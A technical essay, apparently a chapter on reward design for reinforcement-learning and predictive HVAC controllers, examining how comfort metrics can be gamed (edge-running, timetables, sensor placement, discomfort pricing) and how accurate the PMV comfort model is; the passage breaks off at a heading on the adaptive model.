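Keeping a room near the edge of its temperature band saves energy, and there is some evidence that occupants lose little comfort. *Are 'class A' temperature requirements realistic or desirable?* (Arens, Humphreys and colleagues, 2010) used three databases of occupant satisfaction to test whether people benefit from narrower temperature ranges, which take more energy to maintain. It compared the three classes of range in comfort standards, from A, the narrowest, to C. People were no more satisfied with class A than with the wider classes, and B and C differed little. If tighter control doesn't raise satisfaction, a controller that uses the whole range is probably doing little harm. People also dress more warmly in winter, so a room near the lower limit in January and near the upper limit in July may suit them better than a constant temperature.

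Occupants can also agree to violations in advance. Shi and Jones built a controller that lets a resident set a budget for them. It uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the building and carries out the first step of each plan. The controller widens the temperature band to save energy when violations are under budget and narrows it when they are over. In a simulated one-zone building, a budget of 0.005 kelvin-hours per step cut energy use by 31.9 percent and violations by 36.2 percent compared with the default controller. In three six-day tests in an occupied home, average violations stayed close to or below the budget.

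Even an agreed budget can allow days that the resident might not have had in mind. With fifteen-minute steps, a budget of 0.05 kelvin-hours per step allows 4.8 kelvin-hours a day, which covers both controller A's mild chill and controller B's very cold hour. Shi and Jones limit how far the controller may widen the band, for example to 1 K, which would keep it from planning B's cold hour. Unused budget can also build up over time. At 0.02 kelvin-hours per step, a month without violations leaves 57.6 kelvin-hours, enough for the home to spend more than two days 1 K outside its band without exceeding the average. This possibility follows from the formula, and a shorter averaging period would remove most of it.

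Edge-running is a problem partly because designers set the limits at temperatures that some occupants are expected to find uncomfortable. The 2018 space-heating study takes 21 °C as the optimum and associates a band of 2 °C with 90 percent acceptability. The overheating study sets its limit where a comfort model predicts that 80 percent of people will find the temperature acceptable, which leaves one person in five dissatisfied. A controller could keep the building at that limit all summer and still get a perfect score. The dissatisfied people may well be the same ones every day, since some people always feel the cold or the heat more than others.

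The comparison of classes doesn't settle this, because a building whose temperature varies across a wide range differs from one that stays at the edge of that range for months. Staying at the edge also removes the safety margin. If a thermometer reads 0.5 K too high, a room controlled to 22.5 °C is actually at 22 °C, which is still comfortable, but a room controlled to the lower limit of 21 °C is actually at 20.5 °C, which is outside the band.

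Most of the disagreement is about the width of the band and the quality of the measurement. With a band 3 K wide and a good thermometer, edge-running moves a room 1.5 K from the middle, and the findings on temperature classes suggest that the energy saved justifies this. With a band 6 K wide, or a limit that already allows a fifth of the occupants to be dissatisfied, the unrecorded loss of comfort may be large. A controller that runs at the edge of such a band or limit is gaming the measure if the baseline kept the room near the middle and people preferred it there.

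### Aiming for the middle

The obvious repair is to reward closeness to a target inside the band. Hagström, Garg and Oliveira (2024), in *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems*, did so for simulated data centres. For each zone their comfort term is

$$e^{-0.2\,(T-22.5)^2} - 0.1\,v$$

where $v$ is the violation of a band from 18 °C to 27 °C. They put the target at the midpoint to encourage the controller to stay as far from the edges as possible. The term equals 1 at 22.5 °C, 0.82 one kelvin away, 0.45 two kelvins away and only 0.02 at the edge of the band. Every 100 kilowatts of power costs 1 in the same reward. A controller that moves a zone one kelvin off the midpoint must therefore save about 18 kilowatts to come out ahead.

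The bell shape's weakness is that it flattens towards the edges. Going from 26 °C to 27 °C lowers the reward by only 0.07, which a saving of 7 kilowatts would offset. When staying near the midpoint takes too much energy, the controller therefore has little incentive to avoid the last kelvin before the limit, where a safety margin is most useful. Beyond the limit the penalty steepens again to a little over 0.1 per kelvin. A penalty based on the squared distance from the target doesn't flatten, because each further kelvin adds more to the penalty than the one before.

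Any midpoint target uses extra energy. At 0 °C outside, holding 22.5 °C instead of 21 °C takes about 7 percent more heat. A midpoint target also penalizes the controller for letting a building drift or for cooling it ahead of a hot afternoon, even when occupants wouldn't mind. A narrower band is a compromise. *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control* (2022) requires bedrooms to stay between 23 °C and 24 °C at night, so a controller that keeps the temperature at the edge of the band is only half a kelvin from the middle.

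The midpoint may also be the wrong target. The 2018 study's optimum of 21 °C is the lower limit in a common version of the Brussels test house, where the midpoint is 22.5 °C. If 21 °C is best, an edge-running controller keeps that house at the ideal temperature, while one trained to hold the midpoint makes it 1.5 K too warm at extra cost. A midpoint target fixes edge-running only if the designer has evidence, beyond the two limits, that people prefer the middle.

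### Homes that are empty on the timetable

Heating an empty building wastes energy, so many designers relax or remove the comfort penalty when they expect nobody to be there. In *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), the Brussels house has a band of 21–24 °C when occupied and 15–30 °C otherwise. The sbsim reward in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* drops the comfort term during unoccupied periods.

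A timetable is a proxy for whether anyone is home. Suppose the single-store house with an $R \times C_z$ of 20 hours follows the Brussels family's weekday timetable, which expects nobody home until 8 p.m. If the heating stops at 7 a.m. with the house at 21 °C and the outside air at 0 °C, the house cools to 15 °C by about 1:45 p.m. Someone at home with the flu would spend the afternoon at 15 °C, yet the controller would have a perfect comfort score. Further training would not correct the problem, because the reward includes nothing about that person.

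This exploit follows from the formula, and simulations with fixed timetables can't be used to estimate how often it would matter, because in them nobody is ever home when scheduled to be out. In Ziadi and colleagues' residential schedule, 20 percent of the occupants (7 of the 35 people in the eight zones) are still home between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., which is why a simple switch between occupied and empty is risky. Their penalty applies at all hours, so it covers those seven people.

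The hours around a switch also cause problems. Liebeskind and colleagues moved each switching time by up to an hour so that their controllers couldn't rely on a fixed schedule. The baseline controller, which doesn't heat in advance, accumulated 59.1 kelvin-hours of violation, 29.3 of them in the two hours after a switch. The learned controllers received forecasts of the limits and could warm the house in time. But these forecasts were exact, which rewards a controller for reaching the lower limit just as the family is due. Anyone who came home an hour early would find the house still warming up, and no penalty would be recorded.

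An occupancy sensor would help if it could detect someone asleep or sitting still. A cheaper option is to relax the band less. The 2022 bedroom study lowers its minimum only to 21 °C by day in the heating season, so a person who stays home is a little cooler than at night but hardly cold. However, the controller must then keep heating rooms that are usually empty.

### Where the thermometer is

A temperature band is checked against the reading at a sensor, which may not be where the people are. In American houses, one sensor near the thermostat often controls heating and cooling for every room. Mulayim, Severnini and Bergés studied room-by-room records from 1,000 such houses and found large temperature differences between rooms. They also cite research showing that temperatures in typical Canadian homes stayed within 1 °C of the thermostat reading only about 40 percent of the time.

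One of their measurements shows how a controller could exploit temperature differences between rooms. When a utility asks homes to cut demand, the equipment pauses and room temperatures drift. Other rooms typically stayed comfortable for either 70 percent more time or 40 percent less time than the room with the thermostat. Suppose the thermostat's room stays inside its band for an hour after the heating stops. A bedroom that stays comfortable for 40 percent less time leaves the band after 36 minutes, and for the next 24 minutes the controller saves energy without recording a violation. The temperature differences were measured in real buildings, but under ordinary thermostats, where they are a measurement error. The prediction that a learned controller would time its pauses to exploit them is derived from the formula.

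Misplaced sensors matter more when a controller keeps the temperature near the edge of the band. Mulayim and colleagues found that even when a thermostat averages several sensors, the coldest room is typically about 1.7 K below the average and the warmest about 1.4 K above it. With the average at 22.5 °C, the coldest room is at 20.8 °C. If a controller lowers the average to 21 °C, that room falls to 19.3 °C, but the score stays the same.

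Even a thermometer in the right room may not measure everything that affects how warm people feel. For someone sitting still in gently moving air, the felt temperature is roughly the average of the air temperature and the temperature of the surrounding surfaces. After a cold night, a fan heater can bring the air to 21 °C while the walls and windows are still at 17 °C, which feels like about 19 °C. If the band applies to air temperature, the controller earns a full score as soon as the air reaches the band. This exploit, again derived from the formula, disappears if the score uses the average of the two temperatures, as it does in the Brussels test house, but few buildings measure surface temperatures.

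*A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020) gives the most direct example of a badly placed sensor. Its comfort term depends on how close the supply air, the air that the equipment sends into the building, is to the occupants' average preferred temperature, and doesn't include room temperature. The controller sets the supply air temperature itself, so it can earn the full comfort reward without affecting anyone's comfort. If people prefer 22 °C and the controller supplies air at 22 °C, that air can't cool a room already at 22 °C, so a room full of people and computers will grow warmer while the comfort score stays perfect. A second cooling system in the same building may have made up the difference, and the reward included that system's energy use, but the comfort term would stay at its maximum even if every room were too hot.

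Adding sensors where people sit is a sensible remedy, but it may raise energy bills. Mulayim and colleagues found that homes with more sensors used more energy for cooling, while the effect on heating energy ranged from a 19 percent decrease to a 25 percent increase.

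## The price set on discomfort against energy

Even with a thermometer at every desk and an agreed temperature band, a designer still has to decide how much energy a warmer room is worth. The designer does this by setting the weights on discomfort and energy in the reward. Their ratio, $w_C/w_E$, is the price of discomfort, meaning the most energy the controller should use to remove one kelvin-hour of it. If this price is too low, the policy that maximizes the reward can be one that leaves people cold, even though the comfort measure records the full temperature shortfall.

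### One kelvin for 0.1 units of energy an hour

Suppose that keeping a room one kelvin warmer takes 0.1 units of energy an hour. The reward subtracts one point for each unit of energy and $w$ points for each kelvin-hour below the lower limit. A room that sits $v$ kelvins below the limit saves $0.1v$ points an hour and loses $wv$. Compared with a room held at the limit, its hourly reward changes by

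$$(0.1 - w)\,v$$

When the discomfort weight $w$ is 0.09, the controller gains 0.01 points an hour for each kelvin the room is below the lower temperature limit, so the best policy is not to heat at all. Raising $w$ to 0.11 turns that gain into a loss of the same size, and the best policy is then to hold the room exactly at the limit. A designer who tries weights of 0.05 and 0.2 will get an unheated room with the first and a comfortable one with the second, and no weight will produce a steady compromise.

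A squared penalty behaves differently. The hourly change is then $0.1v - wv^2$, which is largest at

$$v^* = \frac{0.1}{2w}$$

With a squared penalty, a weight of 0.1 leaves the room 0.5 K too cold, and a weight of 1 leaves it 0.05 K too cold. No finite weight brings the violation to zero, because the penalty barely rises as the room first drops below the comfort limit, while the energy saving starts at its full rate. A linear penalty eliminates the violation once its weight is high enough, but it doesn't give the designer the same gradual control.

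The break-even price also changes with the weather, because a heat pump needs more electricity to deliver the same heat when it is colder outside. Take a house that loses 200 watts of heat for each kelvin it is warmer than outside, with a heat pump that delivers four units of heat per unit of electricity on mild days and two in hard frost. Keeping the house one kelvin warmer then takes 50 watts of electricity on mild days and 100 watts in the frost. If the designer sets a linear price of 75 watt-hours per kelvin-hour of discomfort, the best policy heats the house in mild weather and lets it go cold during a long frost. The designer could predict this from the formula, but would miss it by testing the controller only in mild weather.

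Discounting can further lower the effective price of discomfort, because energy use is counted when the heating runs, while comfort is counted only once the rooms warm up. With a discount factor of 0.97 per fifteen-minute step, comfort six hours later counts for 48 percent of its full value. In a house with underfloor heating that slow, the controller would act as if the designer had set the price at about half its actual level.

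### Prices in watts

Designers seldom convert the weight between discomfort and energy into units that would make it easier for occupants to judge whether it is too high or too low. *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) is an exception. Its reward subtracts one point whenever the temperature the occupant feels is outside 23–25 °C, and divides the energy term by 30,000. According to the paper, this makes a 1 percent improvement in comfort equivalent to 300 watts.

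More often the price is implicit in scaling constants. The default reward in the simulator Sinergym gives energy and comfort a weight of 0.5 each and, according to the documentation page *Rewards*, multiplies power by 0.0001 per watt and discomfort by 1 per degree. One degree of discomfort therefore counts as much as 10,000 watts. In a house where an extra kelvin takes 100 watts, that is a hundred times the weight needed to justify heating. In a large building where an extra kelvin takes 20,000 watts, it is half the weight needed, and the best policy is to turn the heating off. Sinergym's developers warn in the documentation that users must update these constants for other buildings. They also offer an hourly version of the reward that ignores discomfort outside working hours, which are 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. by default.

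A price can also depend on how uncomfortable the rooms already are. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained a controller for an occupied house in Madrid with the reward

$$r_t = -\left[\,0.75\,\lambda_P P_t\,(1+V_t)^{-1/2} + 0.25\,\lambda_C V_t\,\right]$$

where $P_t$ is the heat pump's power and $V_t$ is the violation of the temperature band, averaged over the zones. Dividing by the square root of $1+V_t$ makes energy cheaper when rooms are uncomfortable, so that the controller will spend more to fix them. At an average violation of 3 K, energy costs half as much.

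But the same division also reduces the energy penalty when rooms are uncomfortable. With the energy weight of 0.75 that Manjavacas and colleagues chose, this reduction outweighs the discomfort penalty for a small violation whenever $\lambda_P P_t$ exceeds two-thirds of $\lambda_C$. With Sinergym's default constants, a controller running the heat pump above about 6.7 kilowatts would therefore score better with the rooms slightly outside the comfort band than inside it. This loophole follows from the formula, but there is no sign in the controller's record in the house that it learned to use it. During the test in late March and early April 2026, the only violations were brief peaks of less than 1 °C above the upper limit in one zone, which the researchers attribute mainly to the sun.

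### Twelve prices in one house

Liebeskind and colleagues measured how much the weight on discomfort relative to energy matters compared with the choice of algorithm. They tested three kinds of controller in the simulated Brussels house: model predictive control, SAC, and an older learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Each ran with a linear penalty at twelve logarithmically spaced weights from 0.02 to 2. For every combination of learning algorithm and weight, the researchers tried 128 settings and trained the best one five times from different random starts. They varied the width of the comfort band between runs and kept the test periods separate from those used for tuning. The results are averages over three 14-day periods outside the summer.

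The reward measures energy relative to 0.5 kWh per square metre per day, and the house has 192 square metres. With a weight of $w$, one kelvin-hour of discomfort therefore counts as much as $4w$ kWh of energy. This is 0.08 kWh at the lowest weight and 8 kWh at the highest, or 2 cents and about 2 euros with electricity at 26 cents per kWh.

At the low end, where a kelvin-hour of discomfort counted the same as 0.08 kWh of energy, the best policy was not to heat. Violations reached 2,390 kelvin-hours, an average of about 7 K outside the comfort band over the 14 days. As the worked example shows, removing the discomfort took more energy than this weighting justified. At a weight of 2, the predictive controller used about 415 kWh to remove nearly all of those kelvin-hours, or about 0.17 kWh each, which is more than twice the low-end value.

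The predictive controller started heating at a discomfort weight somewhere between 0.07 and 0.107, while the learned controllers started at lower weights. The predictive controller plans only 24 hours ahead and assigns no value to heat left in the building after that, so its calculated benefit from heating is smaller at the same weight.

Most of the change in energy use came between discomfort weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 2 increased the learned controllers' energy use by only 5 to 9 percent and cut their violations by a factor of about seven. The last violations took the most energy to remove. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one more kelvin-hour took roughly 0.1 to 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Beyond a weight of 2, it took 13 kWh with predictive control, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG, an increase of about a hundredfold over the lower weights.

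Those last figures come from what Liebeskind and colleagues call the hard formulation, in which the controller must stay inside the band however much energy that takes. Some test periods started with the house outside its band, and the house has no cooling, so no controller could avoid violations completely. They therefore approximated the hard formulation with a very large weight, which was 1,000 for predictive control. Once the weight on a linear penalty exceeds a threshold, the best plan is the same as under a strict limit, provided that some plan can satisfy the limit. In the worked example, this happens above a weight of 0.1.

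| Controller | Price of one kelvin-hour (kWh) | Energy used (kWh/m²) | Violations (K·h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none set | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Predictive, weight 2 | 8 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 8 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 8 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| Predictive, hard | 4,000 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 400 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 400 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| SAC, hard | up to 400 | 2.81 | 7.5 |
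| DDPG, hard | up to 400 | 2.76 | 12.7 |

At a weight of 2, the three algorithms differ in energy use by at most 2 percent. Switching to the hard formulation raises energy use by 7 percent for predictive control and by 30 to 33 percent for the learned controllers. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight matter more than the algorithm.

That conclusion holds when the weight on discomfort is moderate but weakens when it is extreme. At a weight of 100, SAC used about a third more energy than hard predictive control for nearly the same comfort. Predictive control at a weight of 2 beat both hard learned controllers on energy and comfort, though it had the advantage of forecasts of the heat from people and appliances, which the learned controllers lacked. Still, much of the extra 30 percent looks like the result of poor learning under a huge penalty, because predictive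 control achieved better comfort with far less energy.

In a more complicated building, the choice of algorithm can matter a great deal even with an ordinary weighting of discomfort against energy. In the eight-zone home that Ziadi and colleagues simulated, SAC saved a lot of energy but had far more violations than PPO, which was trained on the same reward and saved only 2.4 percent. Unless the two policies earned the same total reward, at least one algorithm did not find the best policy for that weighting.

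Giving comfort more weight doesn't always improve it. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, a higher comfort weight reduced the SAC controller's comfort violations in a cold-climate office with hardly any extra energy use. In other cases, the controllers had reached the limit of what they could learn, and a higher weight didn't help.

### Letting the training find the price

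Constrained learning is an attempt to avoid choosing a weight. The designer says how much violation is acceptable, and the training procedure searches for the price that achieves it. This price is called a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$. The usual method works as follows:

1. The designer chooses an allowance $d$ for the total violation, with later violations discounted in the same way as later rewards.
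2. The controller trains on a reward that subtracts the energy used and $\lambda$ times the violation.
3. A second neural network estimates $\hat J_c$, the total violation that the current policy will cause.
4. The program raises $\lambda$ if the estimate is above the allowance and lowers it if it is below:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d),\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

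5. Training continues at the new price, and the program keeps repeating these updates.

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes, and the clip keeps it between zero and a cap. In the worked example, the multiplier starts at 0.05, and the controller leaves the room unheated. The violation exceeds the allowance, so the multiplier rises past 0.1. The controller then keeps the temperature at the limit, the violation falls below the allowance, and the multiplier drops again. It ends up hovering around 0.1, the true cost of a kelvin, so the designer doesn't need to know that cost in advance.

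In *Efficient HVAC Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and EnergyPlus*, Markowitz and Drenkow used a method of this kind on a simulated 12-zone office. The controller learned to stay within the temperature limits and used 5.8 percent less energy than the simulator's built-in controller, compared with a 7.6 percent saving from an ordinary weighted reward in the same building. Markowitz and Drenkow describe the allowance as a "knob" for trading comfort against energy. The designer still chooses the trade-off, but sets it in units of temperature. Because the built-in controller still decided when the system was on, the learned controller had fewer ways to go wrong than the one in the Brussels house.

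Liebeskind and colleagues set the allowance $d$ to zero, and the method failed. A violation can't be negative, so the multiplier could rise but never fall. It would stop rising only if the violation reached exactly zero, which was impossible in a house that sometimes started outside its band. In all ten training runs the multiplier climbed to its cap of 100, so the researchers' choice of cap set the price that training was supposed to find. Violations remained, at 7.5 kelvin-hours for SAC and 12.7 for DDPG, and both controllers used 11 to 13 percent more energy than the baseline. A positive allowance would have let the multiplier settle, as the researchers point out, but someone would have had to choose it.

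Even when the multiplier settles, the constraint limits only the expected total discomfort, averaged over the weather and everything else that varies in training. A controller can satisfy it despite one very cold night if many other nights are comfortable, or despite doing badly in rare weather if it does well in common weather. A designer who wants a limit to hold at every moment has to enforce it outside the learned policy. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a controller for an air-handling unit whose reward covers only temperature, while separate logic overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. A similar override for temperature works only if the equipment is powerful enough to bring the room back within the limit.

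Ziadi and colleagues report a mathematical safety certificate for their PPO controller, meant to guarantee that zones inside the 20–26 °C band stay inside it. Yet in the simulated year, at least one zone was outside the band in 15.4 percent of time steps. If the guarantee had held all year, it would have prevented nearly all of those violations, so some of the certificate's assumptions must have failed for part of the year.

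### The closed valve

The unheated house in Brussels has a counterpart in cooling. For their hotel valves, Ali and colleagues considered an energy term with a target $T$:

$$E_r = \begin{cases} -\alpha\,(E - T) & \text{if } E \ge T \\ +\beta\,(T - E) & \text{if } E < T \end{cases}$$

Energy use above the target lowers the reward, and energy use below it adds a bonus at the rate $\beta$. Here $\beta$ is set to zero because the controller could otherwise earn reward by keeping the valve closed while comfort collapsed.

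They appear to have foreseen this problem rather than observed it. They describe the reward design as proposed and simulated, and report no run in which a controller learned to keep the valve shut. In the real hotel, the controller has only logged its advice. The closed valve is therefore inferred from the reward formula. The worry is still realistic, because the controllers in the Brussels house did learn not to heat when the price of discomfort was low.

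Setting $\beta$ to zero removes only part of the incentive. The target is the fifth percentile of energy use while a unit is active, so nearly all normal operation lies above it, where using less energy still raises the reward. In the configuration that Ali and colleagues deployed, the comfort penalty is capped at 0.4 per step. Each unit of energy above the target, as measured in the energy term, lowers the reward by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If equipment normally runs more than 0.44 above its target, closing the valve therefore raises the reward by more than the comfort penalty can lower it. For the larger air-handling units, $\alpha$ is 2.5 and that threshold falls to 0.27. The reward also includes a small penalty on opening the valve, which adds to the incentive. Fan-coil units, the small units in individual rooms, don't have the energy part of this problem because their reward leaves energy out.

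Raising or removing the cap on the discomfort penalty would address the problem more directly than removing the bonus, because the penalty would keep increasing as the room got hotter.

### The compressor that never stops

*Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* puts all its prices in euros. In the same Brussels house, one kelvin-hour of discomfort costs 1 euro, electricity costs the tariff rate, and each compressor start costs 1.33 cents. Never running the compressor is one of the two ways to avoid the wear charge, but it leaves the house cold, which is far too expensive at 1 euro per kelvin-hour. At the lowest prices that Liebeskind and colleagues tested, never running the compressor would have been the best policy on every term, and the wear charge would have strengthened the case for it.

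SAC learned to run the compressor continuously, with no recorded starts. PPO, trained on the same reward, started it 4.29 times a day in a cold fortnight, compared with 1.07 for the baseline. SAC also cut discomfort in that fortnight from 8.38 to 0.78 kelvin-hours, so running the compressor continuously looks harmless.

The program counted the compressor as running at anything above 0.1 percent of its capacity, a threshold the paper calls permissive. SAC's commands went as low as 0.7 percent in the cold fortnight and 0.1 percent in a typical one. Real variable-speed compressors can't run steadily below about 10 to 20 percent, so a real machine would have had to switch off and start again later. The policy earned its perfect wear score partly through commands that real equipment couldn't follow. This exploit was seen in simulation, and it harms the compressor rather than the occupants' comfort.

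Running continuously also costs much more than the paper's figures suggest. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* values the avoided wear at 20 cents over the cold fortnight and the extra electricity at 10 cents, but the 10 cents is almost certainly per square metre. The paper gives the baseline's energy use as 3.478 kWh, and Shi and Jones report 3.48 kWh per square metre for the built-in controller of the same house in its coldest fortnight. For all 192 square metres, the extra electricity comes to about 20 euros, a hundred times the value of the avoided wear. At that figure, each kelvin-hour of discomfort that SAC removed cost about 2.60 euros, although the reward valued it at 1 euro. PPO spent 31 percent less on electricity than the baseline and still had 18 percent less discomfort. By the prices in the reward, PPO very probably did better, even with all its extra starts. Putting everything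 in euros makes trade-offs easier to judge only if every term covers the whole house.

### Who should set the price

In most studies the designer chooses the weight given to energy against discomfort by trial and error. In the Madrid house, the occupants chose a comfort band for each zone, but Manjavacas and colleagues chose the energy weight of 0.75 after preliminary tests in which it saved energy "without compromising thermal comfort". In a simulated winter at that weight, one bedroom fell as much as 2 °C below its comfort band in the coldest months. Because the reward averages violations over the seven zones, a 2 °C violation in one zone adds less than 0.3 °C to the average. Someone sleeping in that bedroom could have changed the band but not the weight, and the two-week test in spring was too warm to show how this would affect them.

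A controller can use occupants' feedback to define discomfort without letting them decide how much it counts against energy. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) bases its discomfort penalty on what occupants report, but a separate parameter, $\beta$, sets the weight of that penalty against energy. The energy term uses the wholesale price of electricity, so if that price rises tenfold, the controller will use only a tenth as much energy to prevent the same amount of reported discomfort. There is a good argument for this, since electricity is scarce at such times, but occupants may need heat most during a cold spell that also drives up the price.

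Shi and Jones argue against asking users to set a comfort weight, because nobody can tell in advance how much discomfort a given weight will produce. In an occupied Swiss home, they ran ordinary predictive control for two days at each of three weights. Violations averaged 0.006 kelvin-hours per step at a weight of 50, 0.016 at 5 and 0.054 at 1. The weather differed between the runs, so even with these figures a resident couldn't predict the next month's discomfort. With their kelvin-hour budget, the user chooses the amount of discomfort directly.

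Separate budgets also let people in the same building choose different limits on discomfort. In a simulated two-room apartment, Shi and Jones gave both rooms a tight budget and then loosened one of them. Violations in the loosened room rose about two and a half times, while those in the other barely changed. Energy use fell by less than 2 percent. Keeping both budgets tight would therefore have used very little extra energy, which would have been hard to see with a single price for the whole apartment.

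In an owner-occupied home, the resident should set the price, since the same person pays the bill and feels the cold. In a rented flat or an office, an owner who sets it alone has a reason to set it low. Occupants, or someone who answers to them, could sensibly set a limit on discomfort, and the owner could choose a price within that limit. The limit should allow some discomfort. At the cap in the Brussels study, one kelvin-hour was worth 400 kWh, or about 104 euros, and hardly any resident would pay that to avoid being one degree too cold for an hour.

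Whether a low weight on discomfort counts as a deliberate choice or as reward hacking depends on what the designer foresaw. In the unheated Brussels house, the controller made exactly the trade-off that the weight specified. But with a linear penalty, the controller switches abruptly between heating and not heating as the weight changes, so a designer could choose a weight that looked like a mild preference for saving energy and get a house with no heating.

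Converting the weight into money helps separate these cases. At the lowest weight in the Brussels study, the reward valued an hour of being one degree too cold at 2 cents for a family of five. A designer who keeps the weight after seeing that figure has chosen it, and the family can hold the designer responsible. If the figure shocks the designer, the weight was a pricing mistake, which a better comfort measure wouldn't have prevented.

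## Predicted mean vote as a reward

A temperature band doesn't account for humidity, moving air, cold walls or clothing. Predicted mean vote (PMV) combines all of these in one number, so a controller rewarded on PMV should in principle keep people more comfortable than one rewarded on temperature. But a formula with six inputs also gives the controller more ways to reach a good score, and designers have to guess the inputs that the building doesn't measure.

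### From a heat balance to a vote

The Danish engineer P. O. Fanger developed PMV in the late 1960s. According to van Hoof (2008), in *Forty years of Fanger's model of thermal comfort*, Fanger based it on college-aged students and meant it for steady conditions in air-conditioned buildings in moderate climates. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) later adopted the formula as a standard. The version in ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2005) works as follows:

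1. Activity determines the heat the body produces, $M$, in watts per square metre of skin. Someone typing at 1.2 met produces about 70.
2. The body loses heat through moisture that diffuses through the skin, through sweat, through breathing, by radiation to the surrounding surfaces and by convection to the air. Radiation and convection depend on the surface temperature of the clothing, which a computer finds by repeated approximation.
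3. Subtracting the losses from the heat produced gives the imbalance, $L$. The formula assumes the skin temperature and sweating of a comfortable person at that level of activity, so $L$ shows how far the surroundings are from keeping such a person in balance.
4. A factor that depends on activity converts the imbalance into a vote:

$$\text{PMV} = \left(0.303\,e^{-0.036M} + 0.028\right) L$$

A typist in light summer clothes (0.5 clo) sits in a room where the air and surfaces are at 26 °C, the relative humidity is 50 percent and the air moves at 0.1 metres per second. The typist loses 41 watts per square metre of body surface through radiation and convection, 16 through moisture and sweat, and 6 through breathing. The body produces about 7.3 watts per square metre more heat than it loses. At this level of activity, that excess is multiplied by 0.0525 to give a predicted mean vote (PMV) of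 +0.38, between neutral and slightly warm. Cooling the room to 24.7 °C would bring the PMV to zero.

The model calculates heat losses mostly from physics, but the conversion into votes comes from experiments in which researchers held conditions in climate chambers constant and asked people how warm they felt. The model is based on 1,396 subjects, according to *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019).

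People in the same room vote differently, so Fanger added a second formula for the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD):

$$\text{PPD} = 100 - 95\,e^{-0.03353\,\text{PMV}^4 - 0.2179\,\text{PMV}^2}$$

| PMV | PPD |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| ±0.5 | 10% |
| ±1 | 26% |
| ±2 | 77% |

PPD counts people as dissatisfied if they vote cool, cold, warm or hot, so someone who feels slightly cool counts as satisfied. Even at a PMV of zero, the formula predicts that one person in twenty is dissatisfied, so a controller penalized on PPD can never bring its penalty to zero.

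The formula for PPD makes it rise with the square of PMV near neutral. It therefore behaves like the squared temperature penalty there, and the best policy always stops a little short of neutral. Far from neutral, the formula makes PPD level off. It reaches 99 percent at a PMV of -3, so in a very cold room it acts like a capped penalty.

### How often the prediction is right

Cheung and colleagues compared PMV with votes that people cast in real buildings. They used 56,771 records with both a vote and a PMV from the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, which pools more than 50 field studies. Rounded to the nearest point on the seven-point scale, PMV matched the person's vote 34 percent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 14 percent of the time, and always predicting "neutral" would have been right 41 percent of the time. A simple model based on air temperature alone was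 also more accurate than PMV.

Other tests give similar results. *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* (Du, Lian and colleagues, 2022) used 41,977 records from China and found that PMV was right 41 percent of the time in air-conditioned buildings and 32 percent in buildings running without heating or cooling. *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models* (Tartarini and Schiavon, 2025) tested the ISO formula and the modified one in ASHRAE's Standard 55, and found that each was right about a third of the time. PMV also failed to predict participants' votes in *AutoTherm* (2022), a dataset of comfort ratings from rooms and vehicles.

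PMV's defenders can fairly object that it is meant to predict the average vote of a large group, in which individual differences should cancel out, rather than one person's vote. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) accepts this defence, calling PMV useful in aggregate despite its 33 percent accuracy for individuals. Models fitted to a person's own votes do much better at predicting that person's comfort.

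To test the defence that PMV is accurate for groups, Cheung and colleagues averaged the votes at each level of PMV. If the defence were right, the average vote would rise by one point for each point of PMV, but it rose by only 0.41. When the formula predicted "cold", the average person felt between neutral and slightly cool. Individual differences can't explain the gap, since they should have averaged out.

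Errors in the inputs might explain some of it. The studies often had to estimate clothing and activity, and errors in those estimates spread the calculated PMVs over a wider range than the true ones, which flattens the relationship with the votes. The formula could therefore be better than 0.41 suggests. A reward based on PMV would still suffer from these errors, because a building controller usually has worse estimates of clothing and activity than a field researcher with a questionnaire.

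PPD was also inaccurate when Cheung and colleagues calculated it from PMV. Where PMV predicted a neutral sensation, about a quarter of the votes rated the conditions unacceptable, compared with the 5 percent that PPD predicts. Where it predicted cool or cold, about three quarters rated them acceptable. But when the researchers calculated PPD from the sensation people reported, it was accurate to within a few percentage points between slightly cool and slightly warm. The main fault is therefore in PMV's prediction of what people feel.

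Because of these errors, the reward exaggerates discomfort far from neutral, and the controller uses energy to prevent complaints that few people would have made. At neutral, the reward is at its maximum even though perhaps a quarter of the occupants are unhappy, so the controller can't increase its reward by making them more comfortable. Tartarini and Schiavon recommend using PMV only between -0.5 and +0.5, to judge whether a large group would find a room neutral. Outside that range, PMV indicates whether people feel warmer or cooler than neutral, but not by how much.

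A controller rewarded on PMV can still keep a room reasonably comfortable. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) tested three ways of controlling a room using a group's PMV and asked the participants how warm or cold they felt. Between 53 and 60 percent of votes were exactly neutral, and between 87 and 98 percent were within one point of neutral. But people tended to feel warmer than PMV predicted, and a controller that relied only on the formula could not have corrected for that.

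### The adaptive model

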